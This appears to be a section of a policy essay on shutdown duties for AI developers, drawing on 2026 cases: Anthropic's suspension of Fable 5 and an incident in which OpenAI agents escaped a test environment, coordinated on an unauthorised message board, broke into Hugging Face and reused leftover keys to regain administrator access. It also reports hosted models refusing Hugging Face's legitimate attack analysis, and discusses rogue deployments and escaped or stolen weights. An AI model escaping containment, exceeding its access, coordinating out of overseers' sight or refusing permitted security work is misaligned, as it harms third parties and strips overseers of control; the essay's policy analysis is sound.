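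News reports differ on how long the suspension lasted. Fortune (2026) put it at two weeks and DW at about three, while McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counted 19 days. Tech Jacks Solutions dated the return to about 18 June, but Anthropic says that the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and that Fable 5 returned on 1 July. McCann's count is therefore right for Fable 5. Anthropic promised to restore the model on partners' clouds as soon as it could, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on AWS's service the same day.

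The withdrawal disrupted users immediately. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reported that running sessions began to fail. But older Claude models remained available, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for a year would have been much more disruptive. Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

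The episode shows that a cooperative developer can withdraw a hosted model from customers around the world within hours, even when other companies also sell access to it. This is good evidence for the defenders' view that a duty on developers can work for hosted models. But Anthropic only cut off access, which is less than the full shutdown that SB 1047 described. It developed and tested new safeguards during the suspension, so it probably kept running the model internally. The withdrawal therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic could stop every copy in its own data centres.

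It also could not test a recall of outside copies, because Anthropic had not published the weights. But it raised doubts about how much withdrawing one model can achieve. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic checked, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The tested models included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which is known for open-weight models.

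Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 was no worse than its rivals, and the government may have had concerns that its letter did not explain. But if Anthropic's tests were right, the order took a hosted model away from its users for 19 days while the ability that had alarmed officials remained available elsewhere. An order against one developer can remove a dangerous ability only if no other model has it.

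### The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was close to what SB 1047's scientific supporters had feared, because the models took harmful actions without being told to.

The agents and their weights were on OpenAI's research machines, where an off switch works best, and the agents reached Hugging Face over the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards for the test. OpenAI controlled both copies, so the shutdown duty in the final version of SB 1047 would have applied to them if their training had passed the bill's thresholds.

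Yet OpenAI was not the first to stop the attack. OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's own systems before the two companies compared notes. These dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
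| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff advise that the test run need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the research model's family has stopped and that they have locked down its weights |
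| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and operation of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another saved version from the same family, which it had missed |

OpenAI could have stopped its models at any point in this period. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had recently paused an unreleased model that had escaped from a test environment and posted to GitHub. Staff stopped the tests soon after they investigated the alert of 19 July, but by then eight days had passed since the break-in began, and the attack on Hugging Face was over.

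Nobody at OpenAI deliberately ended that attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The activity wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July, but the investigators did not know why so many ended at the same time. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the models had apparently been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

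Requiring OpenAI only to have an off switch would therefore have changed little. SB 1047's requirement to write down the conditions for a shutdown might have helped more. If OpenAI had promised to stop any model that reached the internet without permission, what its staff saw in late May would have triggered a shutdown more than six weeks before the break-in. But a vague promise to stop models that posed a serious danger might not have helped, because the staff who responded in June did not think the situation was that serious.

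OpenAI has since moved towards firmer rules. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it promised clearer instructions on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI wants severe problems to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown. It also said that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

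Another weakness is that a duty to stop all controlled copies works only if the developer keeps an accurate list of them. OpenAI was looking for every copy of one family of models, with help from outside experts, and still missed one for several days before finding it on 29 July. SB 1047 did not expressly require such a list, though a careful auditor would probably have asked for one.

Switching off every copy of a model also does not remove keys or code that its agents have left behind, and agents using another model can still use them. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to an OpenAI service.

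GPT-5.6 Sol remained on sale throughout. Withdrawing it from sale would probably have helped little, because the danger came largely from how OpenAI had set up the model for the test. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems when they ran with ChatGPT's public software and instructions.

That finding matters for outside copies because those protections are added to a hosted model separately from its weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without them, as OpenAI did in its test. If a model this capable were available to download, someone could run it in much the same condition as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and its developer could not monitor or stop that copy. This is the strongest support for Mowshowitz's position from the events of 2026.

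But the same incident showed the value of open-weight models. Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with commercial hosted models, but the models refused to analyse the attackers' live commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, and analysed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days, according to Forrester. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for trusted security teams. Hosted models can do this work too, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

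### How capable and widespread the outside copies are

The best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, trail the best hosted ones by some months, though the gap varies by task. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the findings that led to the June withdrawal, but those findings were fairly simple. Anthropic maintained that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

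A lead of several months gives defenders some time to prepare before open models catch up. OpenAI predicted in August that many outside models, including open ones, would soon be about as capable as the models in the Hugging Face incident. It gave no date, but if the gap stays at several months, people could plausibly be downloading models that capable in 2027. OpenAI has some interest in presenting its own failure as an industry-wide problem, but its prediction fits the recent pace of open models.

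The second answer to Mowshowitz therefore holds for any given ability only for a limited time. Hosted models usually acquire a dangerous ability before open-weight models do, and a duty on their developers covers the period in between. Once open-weight models have the same ability, the duty still covers the newest models but no longer controls access to that ability. An open model may do much less damage, though, if defenders have already used the hosted model to find and fix the flaws that both could exploit.

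Chinese open-weight models are already part of well-known American products. Two House committees began investigating the trend in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). The inquiry was still under way in July, when the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) described models built into consumer apps, business software and systems with access to sensitive information. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reported that Cursor had used Kimi to build a product called Composer 2. Airbnb said it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran a few Chinese ones only through approved providers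 based in the United States. These examples don't show how common the models are across the economy.

A company can stop running a downloaded model in minutes, but it may then have to choose a replacement, adjust its software and test everything again. Fable 5's users could go back to older models, although some of their sessions failed, whereas a business that has spent a year fine-tuning an open model has no equivalent to go back to. In an emergency, a government could probably get a well-known American company to switch off its copy the same day, but the company might then spend months repairing its product.

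These cases also show that someone other than the developer can sometimes stop an outside copy. Cursor can stop a copy of Kimi that it runs, even though Moonshot AI cannot. Airbnb's providers can stop the copies on their machines. A duty on the companies that run models, or on the data centres they rent, would cover many of the outside copies in ordinary commercial use, and officials could find most of those companies through their products. Such a duty would be much less useful against someone who runs a model in secret or in a country that ignores a shutdown order.

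The spread of Chinese models through American business only partly supports Mowshowitz's argument. It shows that a duty limited to the developer does not cover a growing number of copies, but the copies at Airbnb and Cursor are not the ones a government would find hardest to stop.

### Stolen and escaped copies

After the Hugging Face incident, *…but have the weights left the server?*, a Substack post, argued that OpenAI should give independent experts evidence that no model had copied itself to someone else's machine, though its author thought such copying fairly unlikely. The request is reasonable because the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the company had been slow to notice what they were doing. If a copy had escaped, locking down the originals on 23 July would not have stopped it.

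An escaped model would still need somewhere to run. The agents at OpenAI depended on the company's test runs, and their attack faded when many of those runs ended. To survive a shutdown, a model would have to move a very large file, obtain enough specialised chips and keep them running, and someone could notice it at any of these steps.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed part of this risk before the July incident. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies monitored them. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop.

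That is fairly reassuring about early 2026, though the companies could withdraw from the exercise without anyone knowing and could remove private information from the report. However, METR (2026) repeated in a progress report that it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It planned a similar assessment for late 2026, which should better show whether developers can still reliably stop their own agents.

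METR's finding does not settle the problem of theft. A rogue agent has to hide from the company whose machines it is using, but a thief can run the weights on their own machines. A foreign government that stole a model would have plenty of chips and strong reasons to keep it running. American officials could not give orders to its data centre, so the obstacles that Colgan and colleagues found to cutting off power in the United States would hardly matter. For such a copy, preventing the theft is much more promising than any shutdown duty.

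### What would change each side's mind

A serious attack using a downloaded model would be the clearest evidence against limiting the duty to the developer's own copies, especially if the attack lasted long enough for a shutdown to have prevented much of the harm. An attack that needed the model's advice only once would be weaker evidence. The release of an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 would also weaken the case for the limit, even if no one had been hurt. Anthropic considered that ability dangerous enough to restrict Mythos 5 to selected organisations, so it would be hard to argue that only hosted copies mattered.

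Both 2026 emergencies involved controlled copies, but this is weak evidence that outside copies are less dangerous. OpenAI could reconstruct what its agents had done from its own records, and nobody keeps such records for every downloaded model. If an outside copy had attacked a company, the victim might never have learned which model was responsible. Better investigation of AI-assisted attacks would make it easier to judge whether outside copies cause less harm or just attract less attention.

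Mowshowitz's position would be weaker if open models reached the abilities of today's hosted models and little harm followed. That would suggest that defenders had made good use of the time before open models caught up, and that losing the ability to shut a model down mattered less than he feared. His position would also be weaker if a practice recall showed that hosting sites, cloud companies and major users could stop most copies of an open model within a day or two. The model could then be shut down for practical purposes, though determined holders would keep their copies.

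Some of the disagreement would remain even then, because it is about how much risk to accept for the benefits of open models. Hugging Face investigated an attack faster because it could run a model that no developer could switch off. Someone planning an attack could value the same model for the same reason.
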